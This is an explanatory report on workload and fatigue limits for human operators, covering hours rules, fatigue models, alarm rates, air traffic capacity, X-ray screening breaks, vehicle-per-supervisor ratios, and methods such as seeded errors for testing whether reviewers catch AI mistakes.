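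NRC's *Alternative to Minimum Days Off Requirements* (2011) later introduced the weekly average of 54 hours to prevent fatigue from building up over weeks. This figure matches the older requirement for reactor operators on 12-hour shifts, who must have at least 2.5 days off a week. That leaves 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours.

Plants can suspend the average for the first 60 days of an outage, when a reactor is shut down for refuelling or repair and much work has to be done quickly. Operators then need only three days off in every 15, which allows an average of 67 hours a week on 12-hour shifts. The daily and weekly maximums still apply, except in a declared emergency. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed replacing many of its prescriptive security and fitness-for-duty rules with performance-based ones, and Pillsbury, a law firm, lists "risk-based fatigue management" among the changes.

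### From a work schedule to a fatigue score

Limits on hours treat two people on the same shift alike, even if one slept all afternoon. Fatigue models are meant to improve on this by estimating sleep. Most are based on a theory that the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély published in 1982. In this theory, the need for sleep grows while a person is awake and falls during sleep, and a body clock makes people more alert at some times of day than at others.

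SAFTE, one of the models that Washington State University used, represents the first part as a reservoir. It drains while a person is awake and refills during sleep, faster when it is emptier. For someone who wakes fully rested and then stays awake, the equations that Steven Hursh and colleagues published in 2004 reduce to:

Reservoir: R = 100 − 1.042h

Body clock: C = (7 + 0.052h) × [cos(2π(T − 18) / 24) + 0.5 cos(2π(T − 21) / 12)]

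Score: E = R + C

Here h is the number of hours awake and T is the time on a 24-hour clock. A score of 100 roughly corresponds to a rested person's normal speed on the vigilance test. The full model also subtracts a few points for grogginess just after waking.

Suppose a train driver wakes at 7 a.m., doesn't nap, and works from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. By 4 a.m. she has been awake for 21 hours. Her reservoir is down to 78.1 and her body clock takes off another 10.5, so she scores 67.6. Over the whole shift:

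| Time | Hours awake | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. | 15 | 92 |
| Midnight | 17 | 82 |
| 2 a.m. | 19 | 73 |
| 3 a.m. | 20 | 69 |
| 4 a.m. | 21 | 68 |
| 5 a.m. | 22 | 67 |
| 6 a.m. | 23 | 68 |

The score stops falling near the end because her body clock is approaching morning. If she had slept until noon and woken fully rested, her score would have stayed above 72 throughout the same shift. Employers rarely know when people slept, so the software estimates it from the schedule. The equations also describe an average person, but people differ a lot in how well they cope with lost sleep.

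### A legal threshold for passenger trains

US passenger railroads must run calculations like this one. They also have fixed limits, including a maximum of 12 consecutive hours on duty followed by at least 10 hours off. eCFR's *Substantive Hours of Service Requirements for Train Employees* also sets a "fatigue threshold". With FAST, scheduling software built on SAFTE, a schedule violates the threshold if the score is 70 or below for at least 20% of the time worked in a duty tour. In the example, the driver's score drops to 70 at about 2:48 a.m. and stays below it until 6 a.m., which is 40% of her shift. To pass, the shift would have to end before 4 a.m.

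The threshold has better evidence behind it than most of the limits on hours. In a 2006 study, Hursh and colleagues used FAST to score the work histories of freight train crews before 400 accidents that involved human error and 1,000 that didn't. The risk of a human-error accident was reliably higher at scores below 70, while other accidents showed no such pattern. If the scores had simply reflected how many trains were running at night, both kinds of accident should have been more common at low scores. But the study doesn't explain the 20%, and it covered freight crews, who often have less regular hours than passenger crews.

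Railroads may instead use another approved program, FAID, in which higher scores mean more fatigue and the threshold is 72. The rule does not require a schedule to pass both programs. The Federal Register's *Hours of Service of Railroad Employees* (2011) records that the working group that helped develop the rule was already concerned about the precision of the models and the threshold.

A schedule that violates the threshold mainly faces closer scrutiny and isn't automatically ruled out. The railroad can reduce the fatigue, for example by providing somewhere to nap, or it can argue that the schedule is operationally necessary and that nothing would bring the score within the threshold. The Federal Railroad Administration reviews these cases and can reject a schedule, but a railroad that later changes its schedules may start using the new ones before the agency decides. Schedules with only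 daytime work need no analysis.

### Exceeding the limits with proof of safety

Under eCFR's *Fatigue risk management system*, the FAA can let an airline exceed any of the fixed limits on pilots' hours if the airline runs its own system for managing fatigue, and that system prevents fatigue-related accidents and incidents at least as well as the limits would. The airline needs a fatigue policy, training, a way for crews to report fatigue, a way to monitor it, a process for reporting incidents, and an evaluation of how well the system works.

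To get approval, an airline tells the FAA which limit it wants to exceed and what data it will collect. The FAA can then grant a temporary exemption so that the airline can fly the schedule and collect the data. It decides on lasting approval afterwards. An airline might use this route to show that extra daytime sleep lets its crews safely work more than nine hours at night. Because the FAA's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems* (2013) defines each system as specific to one operator, a competitor can't simply copy the result.

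Crashes are too rare to show whether a proposed flight is as safe as one the rules already permit, so airlines typically compare crews' sleep, reaction times and sleepiness ratings on the two flights. This is a sensible way to avoid a rigid limit, but it makes the existing limit the standard of safety. If bargaining has set that limit too high, an airline can show that its schedule is equally safe and still have crews who are too tired. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US crashes, believes fatigue management should supplement fixed limits, not replace them.

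### Have limits on hours prevented accidents?

Accident figures can't show whether the pilot rule worked, because US passenger airlines had no fatal crashes between the one near Buffalo and January 2014, when the new limits took effect.

Truck crashes are common enough for researchers to study how hours rules affect them. From December 2017, most long-distance truckers in the US had to record their driving time electronically, which made the hours limits much harder to evade. In a 2021 study, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that violations of the hours rules fell but crashes did not. Drivers at small firms were also caught speeding and driving unsafely more often, plausibly because they were trying to cover the same distance in less time. The study tested stricter enforcement rather than the limits themselves, so the limits may still prevent crashes compared with having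 none.

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have randomly assigned schedules to residents, doctors training in a specialty. In 2004, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported an early trial in intensive care units at a Boston hospital. First-year residents made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one with shifts of about 16 hours. In 2011 the body that accredits US training programmes limited first-year residents to 16 hours in a row.

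Two large trials then compared the standard limits with a flexible version that allowed longer shifts. In the first, in 117 surgical programmes, 9.1% of patients died or had serious complications under the flexible version and 9.0% under the standard one. In the second, in 63 internal medicine programmes, deaths within 30 days did not rise by more than one percentage point, the limit the researchers had set in advance as acceptable. That limit is generous, since the results met it without ruling out about nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients. In 2017 the accreditation body again allowed first-year residents to work 24-hour shifts, with up to four more hours for tasks such as handing over patients.

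These results disappointed people who had expected shorter shifts to save lives, but they don't show that fatigue is harmless. Both groups were limited to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. In the internal medicine trial, residents in the standard group slept only 11 minutes more a day than those in the flexible group (7.03 hours compared with 6.85), so a large difference in patients' outcomes was unlikely. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, when information about a patient can get lost.

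In a later trial, reported by Landrigan and colleagues in 2020, six children's intensive care units replaced shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of up to 16. Residents made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts, compared with 79.0 on the longer ones. But each resident also had more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7, and the increase in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned the number of patients, and results varied widely between hospitals, so the trial doesn't prove that the heavier load caused the errors. It is still a strong reason not to shorten shifts without adding staff.

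### How many decisions fit into an hour?

The FAA kept a limit on pilots' flying time separate from its limit on duty time, because a duty limit doesn't distinguish between flying and waiting. It gives the example of two pilots who are each on duty for nine hours. One flies for five hours and waits at an airport for four, while the other flies for eight and waits for one.

The FAA's rule also shortens the day for pilots who make many flights, because take-offs and landings are the most demanding parts of the job. A pilot who starts at 8 a.m. may work 14 hours with one flight, but only 11.5 with seven or more. The rule therefore comes close to counting tasks as well as hours. But the FAA acknowledged that it didn't know how much fatigue each flight adds, and the rule treats a landing in fog the same as one in clear weather.

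Limits on hours alone don't adjust for any of this. An employer who made someone check six times as many AI recommendations in the same eight hours would still comply with the limit. A shorter shift can also leave less time for each case. If an employer cuts a reviewer's day from ten hours to eight but still expects 600 cases, she has 48 seconds for each one instead of 60. She will probably be less tired at the end of the day, but she may miss more errors.

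## How do control rooms limit the load on one operator?

Several kinds of control room limit more than an operator's hours on duty. Process plants set targets for the number of alarms per operator, and air traffic agencies set targets for the number of aircraft per controller. EU airports limit how long a person can look at X-ray images without a break. Researchers have formulas for how many drones or driverless cars one person can supervise, and regulators have begun to set rules for this work.

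### Alarms in a process plant

In a refinery or power station, software raises an alarm at an operator's console when, for example, a pressure goes out of range. The best-known targets for how often alarms should occur come from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. It first published its guide to alarm systems in 1999. The fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has separate tables for the long-term average and for the period after a major upset. It also sorts alarm systems into four states: overloaded, reactive, stable and robust.

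The original targets were less than one alarm per ten minutes on average in steady operation and no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by a company that sells control systems, gives nearly identical figures for the guide's third edition and for IEC 62682, the international standard.

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. In the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a flood starts when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a flood from appearing to stop and restart every few minutes. According to the guidance, IEC 62682 and its American counterpart, ISA-18.2, set a target of less than 1% of the time in flood. In a 30-day month, 1% is about seven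 hours, so a plant could meet the target and still have a flood that lasts most of a shift.

These numbers are advisory. ABB notes that a plant can't claim to comply with EEMUA's guide, because the guide contains no mandatory requirements. IEC 62682 does contain requirements, but its performance figures are recommendations (IEC, 2022). Neither EU law on major chemical accidents nor HSE, Britain's safety regulator, sets a maximum alarm rate. The law requires plants to have procedures for managing alarms, and HSE expects alarm settings to leave operators enough time to respond.

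### Where one alarm per ten minutes comes from

The targets are based largely on the experience of people who run plants. EEMUA says that alarm system users produced its guide, with input from HSE. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* notes that the limits various organisations have suggested were typically not based on empirical research.

The IChemE Safety Centre gives a reason for the average. It expects an operator to take about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover before being ready for the next alarm. That seems reasonable for a slow chemical process, though an operator could probably deal with something else while waiting for a tank to cool.

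The limit of ten alarms after an upset has more support, but the research came later. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier analysis of videos of operators handling upsets in a training simulator. Responding to an alarm took an estimated 49 seconds on average. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, each alarm needs about 49 / 0.8 = 61 seconds, which allows roughly ten alarms in ten minutes.

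Louisiana State University then tested higher rates. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, engineering and construction management students on a pipeline simulator responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. In a second study, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue began to form because 30 alarms took about 13 minutes to handle. Fifteen alarms took less than five.

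The article, written by two people involved in the research, concludes that the published targets are conservative. But the test participants only had to handle alarms, while a real operator also adjusts the process, answers the phone and talks to plant staff. The article itself says that alarm rates in isolation have limited meaning. The professionals also kept up their speed on urgent alarms by neglecting low-priority ones, which the average response time doesn't fully reflect. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) recommends a maximum of one alarm per minute for pipeline control rooms, the same as EEMUA's limit for upsets.

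### How far plants exceed the targets

Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the target for the average alarm rate. None stayed within ten alarms per ten minutes throughout the period, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100. Consoles across the industry probably did worse than this sample, because plants with good alarm systems were more likely to have data to submit. However, the averages include upsets, so they somewhat overstate the alarm rate in steady operation.

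Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) shows much larger gaps, with data from Matrikon, a company that sold alarm management software:

| | EEMUA target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average per ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Peak per ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

The first two rows are inconsistent, because 2,000 alarms a day is about 14 per ten minutes, not 8. The figures are good enough to show that plants were far above the targets, but not to compare industries.

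More recent data comes from Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), which analysed more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the ships kept below 30 alarms an hour, which is five times EEMUA's long-term average. The highest peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, or almost eight a second, which is too many for any crew to respond to individually.

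A moderate average alarm rate doesn't guarantee that operators pay attention. Before the 1998 explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two people, the control room had 300 to 400 alarms a day, according to the Energy Institute. That is two or three every ten minutes, well below the oil and gas average in the table, but operators still routinely ignored them. Even when the rate is low, people may not take alarms seriously if most of them need no action.

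### Aircraft in a sector

Air traffic agencies divide the sky into sectors and assign each to one controller or a small team. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, defines a sector's capacity as the number of flights that controllers can handle in a given time without compromising safety or becoming overloaded. The controller's workload usually sets this limit, since the airspace normally has room for more aircraft.

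In the US, each sector has an alert value, the Monitor Alert Parameter. For more than two decades, the FAA calculated it from how long aircraft stayed in the sector, on the assumption that each one took 36 seconds of the controller's time:

Alert value = average time in the sector, in seconds / 36

*Sector capacity model* (Hof, 2014) gives an example in which 20 flights each spend between five and eight minutes in a sector, with an average of six minutes, or 360 seconds. Dividing 360 by 36 gives an alert value of 10 aircraft at once. The table in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) also gives 10 for an average of six minutes. The table's values stop at 18 aircraft, however long flights stay in the sector, and local staff could raise or lower a value by up to three without wider agreement.

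If each aircraft does need 36 seconds of work, a controller with ten aircraft in this sector is busy all the time, because the ten need 360 seconds of work and each stays for 360 seconds. The formula leaves no margin unless the 36 seconds already includes some.

Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, accept the formula's logic but question using 36 seconds per aircraft in every sector. The formula may allow too many aircraft in a sector where two streams of traffic merge, because each one takes more attention, and too few where they all fly straight through at the same altitude. The FAA probably used a single figure because it had data on how long aircraft stayed in each sector but not on how long controllers spent on them.

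Hanson and colleagues also found that the result depended on choices the policy left open. Leaving out flights that spent less than a minute in a sector, such as those that only clip a corner, raised the calculated value for Miami's sectors by one aircraft on average and by 3.3 at most. In one sector where aircraft stayed just under ten minutes on average, using the average for a single hour instead of the daytime average could change the value by about seven aircraft.

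The FAA replaced the formula in February 2019. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explains that the old formula ignored differences in complexity between sectors, didn't adjust as those differences changed, and didn't cover sectors that controllers often combine. The new values come from a workload model that the FAA developed with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management* describes a MITRE model that estimates the time controllers spend on their tasks and compares it with a threshold.

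In the FAA's current order, *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, the value is a trigger that warns staff that a sector may become less efficient, so exceeding it isn't a violation. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of compliance, and it was also a poor measure of overload. Gilbo, Smith and McKinney (2014), in *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*, criticised the software for flagging a whole 15-minute interval when the forecast exceeded the value for a single minute. Staff were also supposed to lower the value in conditions such as bad weather, but Hanson and colleagues heard that they typically didn't enter the change in the system.

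### Forty-two minutes an hour

EUROCONTROL limits working time more explicitly. It simulates the traffic in a sector and adds up the time the controller needs for each task. According to Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, a sector reaches its theoretical capacity when these tasks take up 70% of the controller's time, or 42 minutes in an hour. The remaining 18 minutes are not for rest, but for work that the simulation can't count as separate events, such as keeping a general watch on the radar screen.

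If each flight in Hof's sector again takes 36 seconds of countable work, 42 minutes of work is enough for 70 flights an hour. Each flight stays for six minutes, so about seven would be in the sector at once, compared with ten under the old American formula. The comparison is rough because the two agencies may not count the same tasks in those 36 seconds.

The need to watch the radar explains why the ceiling is below 100%, but not why it is 70%. ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025) records an anonymous participant at an event asking how EUROCONTROL had chosen the figure, and saying that Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60% and the FAA 90%. These aren't official figures, but they suggest how much the choice could matter. In the example, a 60% ceiling would allow 60 flights an hour and a 90% ceiling would allow 90.

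EUROCONTROL uses its 70% figure for planning. In practice, the binding limit is the declared capacity, which IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, describes as the number of aircraft that may enter a piece of airspace in a given time. This number depends on weather, staffing and equipment, so a sector's capacity can be lower on a day when a controller is off sick.

### Twenty minutes of X-ray images

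Of the four limits, the one on airport screeners is most clearly a legal rule. Under the EU's 2015 aviation security regulation, a person who screens cabin bags by X-ray should normally not review images for more than 20 minutes without a break. They must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images. The rule applies only while images arrive without interruption.

During the ten-minute break from looking at images, the screener can search bags or direct passengers. To keep two X-ray machines running continuously, an airport therefore needs three screeners who take turns. The rule doesn't limit the number of bags, so in the 20 minutes before the break, a screener who looks at four a minute sees 80 and one who looks at eight sees 160.

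The regulation gives no reason for the 20 minutes. The number fits the old finding that people's attention drops within the first half hour of a watch, but studies of baggage screening have had conflicting results on when or whether this happens. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of airport records, using fake threats that software had inserted into images of real bags. Screeners caught fewer of the fake threats in longer sessions with many bags per minute. This decline began within the first ten minutes, but didn't appear in quieter sessions. Daniela Buser, Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger (2020) had people do a simulated screening task for an hour and found no clear drop in detection.

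The first study supports a shorter limit for busy checkpoints, while the second suggests that 20 minutes may be stricter than necessary. Neither result supports 20 minutes in particular. The airport records show real work, but busy sessions may also have differed in other ways, such as having more cluttered bags. The simulation avoided this problem, but its participants did not face a queue of impatient passengers.

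The condition about an uninterrupted flow makes sense if the main problem is the number of images, but it may exempt the wrong people if the problem is boredom, since a screener who sees a bag every few minutes could sit at the machine for an hour. Outsiders can't easily judge how well airports comply, because the EU doesn't publish its inspectors' reports on individual airports.

### Vehicles per supervisor

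Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can supervise the fan-out. A common version of the formula uses two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without help, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it once it does need help:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery drone can fly for ten minutes before its supervisor has to spend two minutes on it. While the drone flies by itself, the supervisor has time for five others, so the fan-out is 10 / 2 + 1 = 6.

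Like the old air traffic formula, this one leaves no spare time. Each drone needs two minutes of work in every 12, so six drones need all 12. The formula also assumes that no two drones need help at the same moment, since a supervisor with no spare time would never catch up. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to the formula, including the time a vehicle waits because the supervisor hasn't noticed it needs help. In their simulation of military drones, this cut the predicted number of vehicles one supervisor could handle by up to 67%, which would reduce six drones to two.

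A simpler correction is to cap the share of time an operator is busy. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight in a simulator. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three measures and were less aware of the situation. The researchers concluded that performance suffers when people are busy more than 70% of the time. For the delivery drones, that cap gives 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so a supervisor could handle four.

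The match with EUROCONTROL's 70% is limited evidence for that figure. The experiment tested only three numbers of missiles, so the decline could have started anywhere between 12 and 16, and the percentage at which it starts is uncertain. The simulation was also short, so it didn't test how Navy staff perform at the end of a long shift.

### Ratios in the rules for drones and driverless cars

Under the FAA's existing rules for small drones, a pilot may fly only one at a time without a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, which would let one person oversee several drones but set no general ratio of drones to people. The proposal would also cap the size of some fleets. For example, a company that delivers packages under the simpler of two kinds of authorisation could have at most 100 active drones. This cap limits the company's total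 traffic but not the load on each employee, since the company could have either two or ten people on duty to oversee the 100 drones.

China's 2023 transport ministry guidelines require at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. The US had no comparable federal ratio in February 2026. That month, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time. Its fleet had about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 per staff member on duty.

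The two ratios cover different jobs. Waymo's staff answer questions that the cars send in unclear situations, such as whether a lane is closed, but don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. At 43 cars per person and a ceiling of 70% utilisation, each car could take up about one minute of staff time an hour. Whether Waymo is above or below that depends on how often its cars send questions. A ratio in a regulation also fails to account for how often cars need help, and three cars that constantly need it are more work than 40 that rarely do. But an inspector can check a ratio easily, as with a limit on hours.

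### When the limit is reached

Flight plans let air traffic managers act before an overload happens. Under the FAA's order, staff should look at least an hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours. When the software predicts that a sector will exceed its alert value, they have to analyse the problem and warn the people who run the sector. Hanson and colleagues list the usual responses: accept the load for a short time, split the sector in two, or add a controller. Managers hold traffic back, for instance by increasing the distance between aircraft or delaying departures, only if these responses aren't enough. A sector that keeps triggering alerts at the same time of day may need new boundaries.

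In *Investigating the capacity benefit of airborne speed adjustment*, Irvine (2015) explains that managers in Europe assign take-off times so that too many flights don't reach a sector at once. Waiting on the ground costs money and annoys passengers, but it is safe. But flights don't always arrive when planned, so the number in a sector still varies. Irvine studied whether pilots could reduce this variation by adjusting their speed, which would let a sector accept more flights.

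The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes is useful mainly after an alarm flood, when engineers review the records and change the alarms. During the flood, alarms can still exceed the limit, and the operator can't postpone a problem such as a leaking valve. According to the Energy Institute, operators who get as few as ten alarms a minute soon abandon the alarm list and look for the problem in other ways.

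A few alarms often cause most of the load. In one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which reduced the average alarm rate by 26%. MarineLink reports that in a pilot project on a cruise ship, engineers cut the number of alarms almost in half over six months by replacing faulty sensors, correcting valve installations and adjusting existing equipment.

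Alarm rates can also fall because people hide or disable alarms. Operators can usually "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time, and Lloyd's Register found ships' crews bypassing alarm circuits. Switching off a console's most annoying alarms lowers its average alarm rate, even if those alarms mattered. ABB's list of measures therefore includes the number of alarms that people suppress without authorisation, with a target of zero.

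Airport checkpoints rotate X-ray screeners while the bags keep coming. This works because a colleague can take over in seconds without knowing anything about the previous bags. An air traffic controller who takes over a busy sector has to learn where each aircraft is and what it is about to do, so rotating controllers every 20 minutes would create far more handovers in which something could go wrong.

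When a remote supervisor has too many requests, the vehicles wait. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. The power cut led to so many requests at once that replies were slow, and cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. A staffing ratio based on an ordinary day would not have prevented this. Waiting is also acceptable only if the vehicle can stop somewhere safe, which a drone low on battery may not be able to do.

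## Can a limit be set on acceptance itself?

The limits in control rooms give operators time to check the machine, but some operators will still accept whatever it recommends. An employer could cap the acceptance rate, or make reviewers take certain steps before they accept anything. It could also plant known errors and require reviewers to catch most of them.

### A ceiling on the acceptance rate

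A fixed limit on acceptance doesn't adjust to how often the machine is wrong. Suppose an employer allows reviewers to accept at most 95% of recommendations, which is the same as requiring them to override at least 5%. If the machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer rejects those 50 and exactly meets the limit. If the machine improves and is wrong in only 10, she also has to reject 40 correct recommendations to comply. If it gets worse and is wrong in 150, a poor reviewer can reject only 50 and still comply, although at least 100 errors get through.

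To adjust the ceiling to the machine's error rate, the employer would need someone to check a sample of recommendations carefully, and that sample would show directly how many errors the reviewers had caught. Reviewers can also meet an override quota without checking anything, by rejecting recommendations where a rejection hardly matters.

Acceptance rates are more useful for comparing colleagues. If the software assigns cases at random, everyone gets about the same share of wrong recommendations. If most reviewers reject about 50 in 1,000 recommendations and one rejects 5, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The difference is a good reason to re-read some of that reviewer's cases, but not to tell her to reject more, because her colleagues may be the ones who are wrong.

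### A minimum review time

A minimum review time is easy to enforce, since the software can keep the "accept" button inactive until the time is up. A one-minute minimum would have ruled out the pace at Cigna, where one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Those claims would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly six times what a full-time employee works in two months. Such a minimum is in effect a limit on throughput, and it works against the most blatant rubber-stamping.

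A required wait before answering probably does less for people who are already trying. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which people had to wait before saying whether a display contained a target. They still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. At work, reviewers can also look away until the time is up or open several cases at once.

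A minimum review time can take time away from difficult cases too. If a reviewer has 480 cases in eight hours and spends 20 seconds on each of the 432 easy ones, she has seven minutes for each of the other 48. With a 45-second minimum, she has just over three minutes. That loss matters if she can tell which cases are difficult, but it matters less if the machine's errors tend to look like easy cases.

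People who check AI output seem to want that discretion. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers. Participants often went through every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses.

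### A judgement before the advice

Another approach is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this because it keeps the advice from influencing the first judgement and leaves a record for auditors.

In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to help them read X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task, but it seems to have made people more attached to their own answers rather than better at judging the AI's.

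In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several designs that force people to reflect. They asked 199 people online to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Together, these designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did, but they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was also smaller for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, and they may be the ones who most need the help.

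In this experiment, people waited before they saw the advice, with nothing to do but think about the problem. A delay after the advice appears may well have less effect, since the reviewer already has an answer to agree with.

The user ratings matter because people find ways around steps they dislike. A reviewer who has to record a first judgement can enter "normal" every time and then copy the machine's answer. In the Dallas laboratory, where 91.8% of cases were negative, those first judgements would have been accurate enough that a supervisor who checked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

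### A second reader

Requiring two people to approve a recommendation limits how often one person's acceptance is final. If each reader catches 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But misses are usually related, because some errors are harder to see than others. For example, both readers might always catch the easiest 70% of errors and each have a one-in-three chance of catching each of the rest. Each reader still catches 80%, but 13% of errors now get past both (0.3 × 2/3 × 2/3). In this case, adding the second reader doubles the reading time and removes only a third of the misses.

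Experiments on whether a second person helps in searches for rare targets have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried. One was having two people search together, and it did not help. Becker and colleagues cite another study in which double reading did help. Two people who search together are not independent, so the first result is weak evidence against separate readings. Even separate readers may become less careful if each knows that someone else will look.

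### Fake weapons in real bags

The methods described so far control how reviewers work but don't show whether they catch errors. Seeded errors test this directly, and airports have used them for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted a fake. If so, the screener checks the bag image again with the fake removed. If not, staff inspect the bag further. The screener's score is the share of fakes detected.

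The closest existing rule to a required detection rate is in baggage screening. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes a similar US rule, with a monthly target that the government keeps secret.

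The scores do partly predict how well screeners detect real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real weapons and other prohibited items through security. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half with each standard deviation in a screener's score. But screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fakes, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener finds 90% of real threats.

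One reason is that some fakes are too easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. In 34%, the screeners found either a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for fakes in bags and 65% for fakes among loose items in a tray. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

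The score also leaves out false alarms, so a screener can raise it by pressing the button more often. At an airport, extra alarms mean more bags to search and a longer queue, which discourages screeners from doing this. Someone who reviews AI recommendations may have no such reason to avoid rejecting too many, so an employer should also count the correct recommendations she rejects.

Managers can undermine the tests too. GAO found that some US airports had switched off the projection software for long periods because it was incompatible with new X-ray machines. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results. GAO also describes covert tests that local staff ran at 40 airports. Screeners did worse at most of these airports when an outside contractor repeated the tests. Officials suspected that screeners had known about some of the local tests, and one small airport had trouble finding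 testers its screeners wouldn't recognise.

### How many seeds does a fair test need?

If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors, her score is 90%, but her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. If she catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%.

A pass mark based on a few seeds therefore produces many wrong verdicts. Suppose reviewers must catch at least 16 of 20 seeds each month. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 90% will fail about 4% of the monthly tests, and so has a 41% chance of failing at least once in a year. A reviewer whose true rate is 70% will pass 24% of them. With 100 seeds and a pass mark of 80, the first reviewer would fail about one test in a thousand and the second would pass fewer than 2%.

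Real screeners differ by less than this, so they are harder to tell apart. Buser and colleagues calculated how many fakes each screener had to see for the scores to reach a given reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck.

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
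| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if the score has consequences for the individual. The average screener saw about 345 fakes in half a year, and in the last period nobody saw the 728 needed for a reliability of 0.9. The number needed had risen because average scores had climbed above 90%, which left little room for differences between screeners. Screeners may have become better at the job, or they may have learned to recognize the fakes, since the airport replaced as few as a tenth of the images each year.

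The figures grow quickly because each seed adds less than the one before. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

To go from 0.7 to 0.9, k has to be about 3.9, so 125 seeds become roughly 481.

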